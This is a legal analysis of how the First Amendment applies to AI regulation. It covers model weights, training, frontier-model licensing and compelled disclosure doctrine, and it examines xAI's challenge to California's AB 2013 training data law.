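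The Supreme Court asked New Jersey for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. The thin complaint is a reason to wait for a better one. The petition also raises a separate dispute about whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas, which the justices could decide without addressing code.

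### Model weights

Weights are harder to fit into these precedents than source code is. A model may have billions of them, all set by an automated process, and an engineer can't tell by reading them what the model will do. Rozenshtein concludes that nobody has a general First Amendment right to distribute them. In his view, code is speech only when people use it as they use other forms of communication, and weights mainly determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

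Rozenshtein also argues that an object isn't speech just because people can learn from it. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, he says that giving someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to teach them how it works, but selling padlocks is still not speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They contrast weights with the algorithms used to train and run models, which the First Amendment probably protects because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. That comparison supports them less than they suggest, because Fletcher left the question open and *Corley* later protected object code that passes between programmers.

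The argument for protecting weights often begins with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Josh Blackman relied on that decision in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) to argue that the First Amendment protects data, and weights are data too. Krause answered that the Court's statement about information was not part of the holding. The law in *Sorrell* limited the sale of records of doctors' prescriptions, and the Court struck it down because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

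A more promising argument is that some people do study weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how models operate internally, analyze openly available models and publish what they find. A scientist who posts a small model so that colleagues can check a result is communicating with them much as Bernstein wanted to. Under Krause's test, that scientist would have a stronger claim than a company that releases a large model mainly for people to run.

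Weights can also get protection indirectly, through the rights of the model's users. The government could not ban a video game on the ground that nobody reads its object code, because games are protected speech and a ban would stop people from playing them. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could violate users' rights in the same way, but he notes that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. His reply is weaker for users who want to run a model privately or to use one that no company will host. Michel Paradis goes much further in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), relying on the protection for editorial judgment in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

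Rozenshtein is probably right that weights are not speech in themselves, but the government's reason for restricting them can still trigger the First Amendment. A requirement to protect weights from theft would raise almost no free speech problem. A ban on publishing the weights of any model that criticizes the police would almost certainly be unconstitutional, even though no one could find the criticism by reading the weights.

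### Training

xAI called the development of a model an "expressive act" in its suit against Colorado. It argued that the state's law on algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its training data and its system prompts (standing instructions to a model) to match the state's views on fairness and race, as JURIST reported. Besides *Moody*, xAI cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

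The argument is plausible for some parts of training. Employees who choose which texts a chatbot learns from, or describe in writing how it should discuss politics, are doing something like an editor's work. The argument is less convincing for a model that scores job applicants, because the score is not obviously a message from the developer. Most of a training run also consists of chips performing calculations for weeks or months, and under *Corley*, commands to a computer are not speech. A developer may have a right to publish its training algorithm without having a right to run it, just as a chemist may be free to publish a recipe for an explosive but not to make the explosive.

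The strength of a free speech claim therefore depends largely on which part of training a law regulates. The three frontier laws don't tell developers what data to use. A legislature trying to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics would find it easier to defend a cap on computing power than an order to remove virology papers from training data, because the order would single out material by subject.

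### Rules aimed at function

When a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, courts usually apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for destroying it. Under the test, such a law is valid if:

1. The government has the constitutional power to enact it.
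2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. It restricts speech no more than is essential to serve the interest.

The fourth condition is less strict than its wording suggests, since later cases do not require the government to choose the least restrictive option. The third condition often decides the case. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *O'Brien* test to a man who had burned an American flag, because Texas's interest in protecting what the flag stood for concerned the message.

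The Supreme Court applied a closely related form of intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent gave up control. The justices doubted that the law regulated expression directly, because it governed who could own the company. They still assumed the First Amendment applied, since an effective ban would burden what users could say and see.

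The Court then found the law content-neutral because it did not single out any topic or opinion, and TikTok could not escape it by changing what it showed. One of the government's reasons, keeping China from collecting data on Americans, also had nothing to do with what the videos said. Its second reason, the fear that China would secretly manipulate what users saw, did concern content, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone.

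The justices held that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. They deferred to the government's predictions about what China might do and declined to require milder measures such as limits on data sharing. A government defending an AI law could cite the decision to show that it may act on a well-supported forecast before any harm has occurred. But the Court stressed that its holding was narrow and relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, so an American developer would have a good argument that its case is different.

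### A licence to release a frontier model

Suppose Congress bars the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a federal office grants a licence. Release includes publishing the weights and offering the model to the public online. The office must refuse a licence if its tests show that the model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, could carry out major cyberattacks by itself, or could escape its developer's control. A company applies to publish the weights of a new model. The office refuses because the model fails the biological weapons test, and the company sues.

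The company would call the rule a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it occurs. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of later punishment, because the public never sees what an official has blocked. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

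The company would first have to show that the licence is closely enough connected to expression. A building permit for a newspaper's new office, for example, is not considered censorship. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher found the connection in how cryptographers use source code. The connection is weaker for model weights, so the company would have a better argument if it relied on the interests of people who want to read the model's answers.

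The reason for the refusal would help the company's First Amendment claim, because its model failed over what it can explain to people and the company could get a licence by training it to explain less. TikTok could not avoid the law against it by changing its content, which was part of the Supreme Court's reason for calling that law content-neutral. The government could more easily defend refusing a licence because a model can break into computer networks by itself, since that is closer to a judgment about function.

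The court would also look at the licensing procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove it was unprotected. Fletcher faulted the encryption rules for lacking similar safeguards. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing exact test thresholds, giving the office 30 days to decide, treating a missed deadline as approval and guaranteeing a fast appeal to a judge.

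Mark and Scher expect courts to allow this kind of licensing as an "administrative prior restraint", even if the First Amendment protects models. They see more legal risk in a rule that classifies AI research as secret, which they consider a classic prior restraint and presumptively unconstitutional. They are probably right that a ban on publishing a paper about a training method would be harder to defend than a ban on releasing weights. But they may rely too much on procedural safeguards. Deadlines and appeals guard against delay and arbitrary decisions, but they don't establish that the government may block a model because of the information it provides. If a court treated the refusal of a license as a restraint on protected content, the licensing office would need strong evidence that the particular model posed a grave danger beyond that of information already in textbooks.

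The government would describe the same licence as a product safety rule. Regulators approve new aircraft designs, drugs and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them, and Mark and Scher take all three as models for AI. On this view, people want the weights in order to run them, as they would an engine. If the court agreed that releasing weights is not expression, it would apply rational basis review, and the licence would easily survive.

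A more cautious judge would assume some effect on speech and apply *O'Brien*. Congress has power over interstate commerce, and preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest. The government would say that this interest is unrelated to suppressing ideas, because it objects to a capability, as it did with the DVD program in *Corley*. This is the weakest point in its case, because the company would answer that a biology lesson works by informing a person, not by running on a computer as the DVD program did.

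On the fourth condition, the government has a stronger argument about published weights than about models offered online. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them, and users can often remove a model's safeguards, so penalties may come too late. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. A judge might therefore decide that monitoring and incident reports are enough for online access, although intermediate scrutiny would leave Congress some room to disagree.

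The government would probably win if the office had refused the licence over autonomous hacking or loss of control, provided that the tests were sound and the office decided promptly. The refusal over biology could go either way, depending on whether the judge sees the model's help as a function it performs or as information it conveys. An office that could refuse any model it considered contrary to the public interest would probably lose if the court found that speech was at stake, because it could reject models for the political content of their output.

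Registration requirements in New York and Illinois are much less vulnerable to this challenge. A company could call them a prior restraint because large developers must register to operate a frontier model there, but officials do not examine the model's output before accepting a filing. A court would probably treat the requirement as ordinary business registration unless an agency used it to delay models it disliked.

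## When a government may compel a company to publish information

A company challenging the disclosure duties in a frontier AI law would probably argue that the state is compelling it to speak. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. If courts applied strict scrutiny to every law that made someone deliver a particular message, few requirements to list ingredients or report accidents would survive. Many do survive because courts treat the required statements as commercial speech.

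### How a court chooses the test

The Supreme Court set out its main test for commercial speech in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted electricity use. The Court held that a government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To regulate any other commercial speech, the government must have a substantial interest, and the regulation must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. The Court found the ban too extensive because it also covered advertisements for energy-saving devices. Later cases relaxed the last requirement to a reasonable fit between the regulation and the government's interest.

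*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a more lenient test for required disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that losing clients might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the disclosure requirement, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own offer. Under *Zauderer*, the required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial. The requirement must also be reasonably related to the government's interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

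A court that follows the full sequence asks three questions:

1. Is the required statement commercial speech? If not, the court usually applies strict scrutiny.
2. If it is commercial, is it purely factual and uncontroversial? If not, the court applies *Central Hudson*.
3. If it is factual and uncontroversial, is the requirement justified, reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome? If so, the law stands.

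A state cannot rely on *Zauderer* merely by showing that a disclosure is factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith treated *Zauderer* as an exception within commercial speech doctrine, so the state must first show that the disclosure is commercial speech.

Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about mailed pamphlets on contraceptives, the Supreme Court added three signs: the speech is an advertisement, it refers to a particular product, and the speaker has an economic motive. None of these is decisive. The Ninth Circuit has also treated statements about the terms of an actual or potential transaction, such as warnings in shops, as commercial speech.

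The burden on a company includes interference with its message as well as the cost of compliance. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that made sellers of sugary drinks devote a fifth of each advertisement to a health warning. The city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

Judges can avoid deciding whether *Zauderer* applies by starting with *Central Hudson*, the harder test for a law to pass. Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, upheld an Oregon law on drug prices under *Central Hudson* and left the *Zauderer* question open. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in November 2026 to part of California's climate disclosure regime, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

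### Whether Zauderer reaches beyond misleading advertising

Zauderer's advertisement was misleading because it left out a fact. Judges disagree about whether the lenient test also covers disclosures required for purposes other than preventing deception, such as protecting health or the environment.

Supporters of a narrow reading point out that the Supreme Court has upheld disclosures under *Zauderer* only to correct misleading advertising. A commentary from the think tank AEI called *Zauderer* "a radically different factual scenario" from a law on social media reports. Justice Clarence Thomas has gone further and suggested that the Court reconsider *Zauderer*. They worry that governments could make companies carry almost any message, provided each sentence was true. A city hostile to guns, for example, could make gun shops display the number of local shooting deaths.

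Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position. The D.C. Circuit applied *Zauderer* in 2014 to labels showing where meat came from. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, has applied it to labels on lamps containing mercury and to calorie counts on restaurant menus. The broad reading fits the Supreme Court's reasoning better, because the Court protects commercial speech largely for the information it gives buyers, and a factual disclosure gives them more information.

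*Moody v. NetChoice* offers some further support. The Florida and Texas laws in that case also required platforms to explain their decisions to remove posts. The majority cited *Zauderer* in telling the lower courts to consider whether those requirements unduly burdened expression, though neither law was about misleading advertisements. But the Court gave only this brief instruction and didn't explain how far the test extends, so the case is a weak basis for predicting how it would rule.

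There is also a dispute about whether *Zauderer*'s lenient test covers disclosures outside advertising and product labels. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit refused to extend it that far. The case concerned federal rules that made companies report any products that had "not been found to be" free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under that decision, a report on a company's website would not qualify for the lenient test merely because it described a product.

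A state that loses this argument can still win under *Central Hudson*, which several disclosure laws have survived. Few survive strict scrutiny, so whether a court classifies a disclosure as commercial usually matters more than which of the two commercial tests it applies.

### What counts as uncontroversial

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court gave more weight to the requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial." California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

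California had also required unlicensed centers to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no license. The Court held that this rule would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice could drown out a center's own message. But the Court said it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

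*NIFLA* left unclear whether the topic or the statement itself must be uncontroversial. If a disclosure rule failed whenever its topic was controversial, companies could avoid most disclosure duties by pointing to a public argument about their industry. The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*. An ordinance in Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court accepted that people disagreed about the danger but upheld the notice under *Zauderer*, finding that it was accurate and did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy." In 2020, a federal judge held that federal rules preempted the ordinance.

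By contrast, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled against a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). California requires a warning on products containing chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer." It listed glyphosate because an international agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and many other regulators disagreed. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply. California had offered a revised warning that described the disagreement, but the majority found that it still suggested a danger most regulators did not recognize. The warning then failed *Central Hudson*, partly because the state could publicize its view by other means.

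Both warnings dealt with disputed science. The results probably differed because Berkeley's notice accurately described federal guidelines, which retailers could acknowledge without accepting that phones were dangerous. California required sellers to suggest that their product might cause cancer, which they had substantial evidence to deny. A disclosure law is therefore more likely to survive a challenge if it requires companies to report a measurement or an official standard than if it requires them to state a disputed conclusion about harm.

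### Reports about policies, risks, prices and emissions

Periodic reports are harder to classify than product warnings because buyers may never see the reports. The table compares how the Ninth Circuit has treated both. Several of the rulings are on preliminary injunctions, not final judgments.

| Required information | Who received it | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone radiation notice | Customers | *Zauderer* | Allowed |
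| Cancer warning for glyphosate | Customers | *Central Hudson* | Blocked |
| Social media companies' policies on categories such as hate speech | State and public | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Risks that online services pose to children | State, in confidence | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Drug prices, costs and reasons for price increases | State and public, with protection for trade secrets | *Central Hudson* | Allowed |
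| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy it buys | Public | *Central Hudson* | Allowed |
| Emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain and among its customers | Public | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Climate-related financial risks | Public | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned Assembly Bill 587, a California law covering social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to tell the attorney general whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on those subjects and give figures on the posts it had flagged and removed. The legislature later added the sale of controlled drugs to the list of subjects.

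The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer* because it only required companies to describe their existing policies, and they could report that they had none. Smith disagreed, writing that existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but that the required reports would reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." California did not try to defend these provisions under strict scrutiny. Smith thought the state could have informed consumers less intrusively, for instance by requiring companies to say whether they moderated certain kinds of speech without publishing their definitions. He left open whether California could require companies to report the text of their terms of service and explain how they enforced them.

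*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) involved a different California law, aimed at online services that children are likely to use. Businesses had to write reports on how their services might harm children, plan how to reduce those risks, and give the reports to the attorney general on request. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement because it made companies "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful content, which the court saw as using businesses as censors. But the court said that requiring reports on other kinds of risk might not raise the same problem.

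Oregon's drug price law fared better. It covered drugs that cost at least $100 a month and had risen in price by 10 percent or more in a year. Manufacturers had to report costs, sales, profits, the highest prices paid abroad and the factors behind the increase. State regulations also required a narrative explanation. The trial judge found the narrative requirement unconstitutional, partly because it made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject.

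Koh reversed that ruling and treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about specific products on the market. She noted that businesses often explain price increases voluntarily, as restaurants do when they add a surcharge for expensive eggs. Judge Carlos Bea agreed that Oregon could collect much of the numerical data, including prices and total sales, but dissented over the explanations of price increases, which he considered noncommercial speech subject to strict scrutiny.

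The newest decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on November 9, 2026. Several business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, had challenged California's climate disclosure laws (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions. Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

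SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes." Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers those from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. The panel held that California may keep requiring companies to disclose both while the case continues. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets," because high emissions may signal a financial risk. According to WilmerHale, the court also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under similar requirements. This reasoning extends the category of commercial speech to information for investors, even when it is not part of an offer to customers.

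California also said it wanted to prevent misleading environmental claims. The panel rejected this reason because the state lacked evidence that companies routinely made such claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A legislature that gives this reason for a disclosure law therefore needs evidence that companies are misleading people.

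Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. The panel held that these figures were too weakly connected to the company's own operations to be commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found that companies would have to rely on other firms' data or on industry averages, which might be no more accurate than estimates the state could make itself. California had also offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduced emissions.

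SB 261, by contrast, failed because the court regarded the disclosures it required as value-laden judgments on a political subject. Companies would have to predict how new legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage might affect them, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court held that California could instead pursue its aims by encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

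The trial judge must still decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the rules on Scopes 1 and 2 could be struck down too. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, and WilmerHale considered further review likely because the panel was divided.

### The line between facts and opinions

Many of these results fit a distinction between reporting facts and giving opinions on contested harms. A company can count its emissions or report a drug's price without taking a political position, but deciding what counts as hate speech or harmful content requires a judgment that many people would dispute. The Seventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Illinois, made a similar distinction in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). It struck down a requirement to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games because deciding which games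 qualified was far more subjective than identifying a chemical in a product.

But the distinction does not explain every case. Scope 3 figures received strict scrutiny even though they are numbers, which companies often have to estimate. In *X Corp.*, the court blocked a requirement to count removed posts as well as the requirement to report definitions. The counts depended on the state's categories, but a company's existing policy on harassment is a fact about the company. Whether a product contains PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, is also a factual question, but in September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring labels on products intentionally made with them, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

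Courts have also allowed some disclosures that look subjective, such as Oregon's requirement that drug manufacturers explain why they had raised prices. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to a federal rule requiring public companies to explain why they buy back their shares, though it found other legal faults with the rule. A company's statement of its reasons can be true or false, but outsiders may find it hard to check.

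The law is least clear on whether a government may compel a company to publish predictions. In the climate ruling, the court counted the uncertainty of SB 261's forecasts against the law, yet federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which also involves judgment about the future. The difference may be that SB 261 required companies to address a politically divisive subject within a framework the state had chosen, while securities rules mostly let a company decide which risks matter to investors. If so, a requirement to forecast an engineering failure should be easier to defend than one to forecast a social harm, though the Ninth Circuit has not decided this question.

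A disclosure law is also more likely to survive if the information concerns the company's own products and operations, as in the cases on drug prices and direct emissions, and if the company does not have to adopt the government's terms for a public controversy. A law that requires numerical answers can still fail on either ground. These two factors will matter in xAI's challenge to AB 2013 and in any future challenge to SB 53's risk summaries.

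### Confidential reports to a regulator

A law that has companies report to an agency in confidence, instead of publishing, is still subject to First Amendment review. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that the amendment does not apply at all to reports made only to the government. But a confidential report doesn't force a company to address the public or put a message in its advertisements. It also spares the company the public criticism that Smith expected social media reports to attract.

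Other appeals courts have been more lenient. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer objected to a tax form that required information about clients who paid in cash. The Eighth Circuit found no compelled speech because he only had to give the government information, not spread a message he disagreed with. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to giving the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of its holdings and its reasons for wanting them kept secret. The D.C. Circuit applied a test close to rational basis review. It considered only the disclosure to the agency because it was too early to rule on publication.

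Koh relied on these decisions when she discussed how courts should treat reporting requirements in general. The drug manufacturers wanted strict scrutiny for every required report that was not commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only for reports that make someone express a political or ideological opinion. Koh preferred Oregon's approach because the tests for commercial speech come from advertising cases and fit official reports badly. A company files a report because the law requires it, not to sell anything. Under those tests, a requirement to disclose price information in every television advertisement could get more lenient review than a requirement to report it to the state once a year.

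She also thought the approach should not necessarily change when an agency publishes what it receives. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. But the Court said the state could generally require fundraisers to file that information with the state, which could then publish it. The public would get the same facts without fundraisers having to recite them while asking for money.

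Koh's view is persuasive, but it isn't yet the law of the Ninth Circuit. She did not have to choose between the two approaches, because Oregon's law survived under both. Her preferred approach also would not have saved the reporting requirements in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which she described as requiring opinions on political questions. A requirement to give such opinions would still face strict scrutiny, even if the reports were confidential.

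Keeping a report confidential can make the reporting requirement harder to defend. If nobody outside the agency sees the report, the state can't easily say that it helps customers or investors decide what to buy. That weakens the arguments that the report is commercial speech and that requiring it directly advances an interest in informing the public. The state would need to show how the agency uses the information, for example to investigate accidents or detect a danger across several companies.

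In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, supposedly in confidence, to help the state police fraud. The Court found that the rule burdened donors' freedom of association and that investigators rarely used the lists. The case did not involve compelled speech, but the same reasoning applies to reporting laws, so a state that collects sensitive information from every company should be able to show that it uses the information.

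A state can require publication while still protecting most trade secrets, as Oregon's law does. The agency generally posts drug manufacturers' reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The manufacturers said they had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the agency had not published any. They argued that using the public interest exception would take their property without compensation. All three judges rejected this facial challenge, but a company can still sue if Oregon publishes a particular secret.

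## xAI's challenge to California's training data law

*xAI v. Bonta* is the leading test of how compelled speech doctrine applies to AI transparency laws. xAI claims that AB 2013 forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal found none of these claims strong enough for a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's reasoning will bind any federal trial judge in California who hears a challenge to SB 53.

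### What AB 2013 requires and what xAI published

The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, whether or not they pay for it. It reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. The statute lists 12 topics, which include:

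- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and how they serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, for which the developer may give ranges
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why
- when it collected the data and first used them
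- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or federal defense. Unlike SB 53, it has no size threshold and no clause that lets developers leave out trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own, but the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

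xAI posted a summary on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. The summary names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called this a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and argued that California might still find it inadequate. OpenAI's summary is just as general. It lists public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the start of collection at around 2018. Anthropic has posted one too.

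Publishing the summary helped xAI establish standing. California argued that the company faced no real threat of enforcement. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only in part and clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state had not ruled out suing it. But the summary also weakened xAI's case on the merits, because if California accepts it as sufficient, the company has complied with the law without revealing any secrets.

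### Why Bernal chose the middle test

xAI asked for strict scrutiny on two grounds. It argued that the law dictates the content of its speech by making it discuss its datasets. It also argued that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts systems with favored purposes and because a legislative analysis mentioned identifying "biases" in training data. On xAI's theory, California wanted to influence what models say by exposing what they learn from.

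Bernal rejected the viewpoint argument. The passage about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and nothing in the statute requires a developer to report on bias or change its model's answers. The exemptions also do little to support xAI's argument, since exempting aircraft software does not favor any viewpoint.

Bernal was more receptive to the argument about content. AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly instead of reporting to an agency, so under the Oregon drug price ruling he started from strict scrutiny and asked whether the summaries were commercial speech. He concluded that they probably were, even though they are not advertisements, because they help people compare AI systems they might buy or use.

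Bernal then had to choose between the two commercial speech tests. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he was inclined to see the summaries as purely factual and uncontroversial, which would normally lead to *Zauderer*. But he thought this case was "even further afield" from the misleading advertising in *Zauderer*, so he applied the more demanding *Central Hudson* test.

This is the weakest step in his reasoning. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the phone radiation case, that *Zauderer* can apply even when a required disclosure is not meant to prevent deception, and trial judges in the circuit must follow that holding. Judge Koh could skip the *Zauderer* question in the Oregon case because the law passed *Central Hudson* anyway, but Bernal did not find that AB 2013 passes that test.

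xAI argued that ordinary consumers can't judge a model from a description of its datasets, and that they care about how well it performs. It already publishes test results in "model cards", short documents that accompany its models. Bernal thought it strained credulity to claim that no consumer could make use of information about training data. But he could not yet tell whether California was demanding more than it needed. For example, the law requires summaries even for old models that few people still use. That uncertainty is why he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which falls short of the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

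xAI has a plausible objection to how he handled this gap in the evidence. Under *Central Hudson*, the government has to justify its law. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about online pornography, the Supreme Court held the government to its burden of proof at the preliminary injunction stage as well. If nobody had yet shown whether AB 2013 was broader than necessary, California arguably should have lost on that point.

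Each side also struggles to keep its arguments consistent. xAI contends that the summaries would be useless to customers but very valuable to rivals. They could be useless to someone planning a holiday with a chatbot, but a hospital or bank buying an AI system may have experts who could use them. California contends that the summaries are too general to reveal secrets but detailed enough to inform a purchase. However, a hospital would learn little from OpenAI's summary about whether a model suits its patients.

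### The trade secrets claim

Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. xAI first has to show that it owns a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. It then has to show that AB 2013 takes that secret. It offers two theories:

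- **Per se taking.** The government takes property whenever it appropriates it, or appropriates the owner's right to keep others out. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of nothing but the right to keep others out, so forced publication destroys it.
- **Regulatory taking.** A court weighs the law's economic impact, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. This test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

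The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give federal regulators health and safety data to sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether disclosing them was a taking depended on what the company could have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law had promised to keep such secrets confidential, so disclosing data from that period could be a taking. It was not a taking to disclose data submitted before that period, when there was no such promise, or after it, when Congress had authorized disclosure.

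Timing therefore matters for xAI, which began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. It can fairly argue that it could not have foreseen the law when it built Grok-1, which it released in November 2023. That argument is weak for Grok-4, which it released in July 2025, ten months after the governor signed the bill. California argued that even in a new industry, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". xAI quoted that line as a warning in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Supreme Court to support the drug manufacturers' appeal in the Oregon case. It wrote that no trade secret would be safe if the state's argument were correct. Its concern is reasonable, because almost any company can expect more regulation of some kind.

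xAI also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report every ingredient they added to each brand, in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists. The First Circuit struck down the requirement as a taking, although no opinion won a majority. The lead opinion reasoned that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets.

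Training data resembles cigarette ingredients, but AB 2013 requires much less detail than the Massachusetts law did. A summary listing "public web pages and licensed books" is more like "natural flavorings" on a label than a recipe. *Reilly* also does not bind courts in California, and in the Oregon case the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the per se theory to trade secrets.

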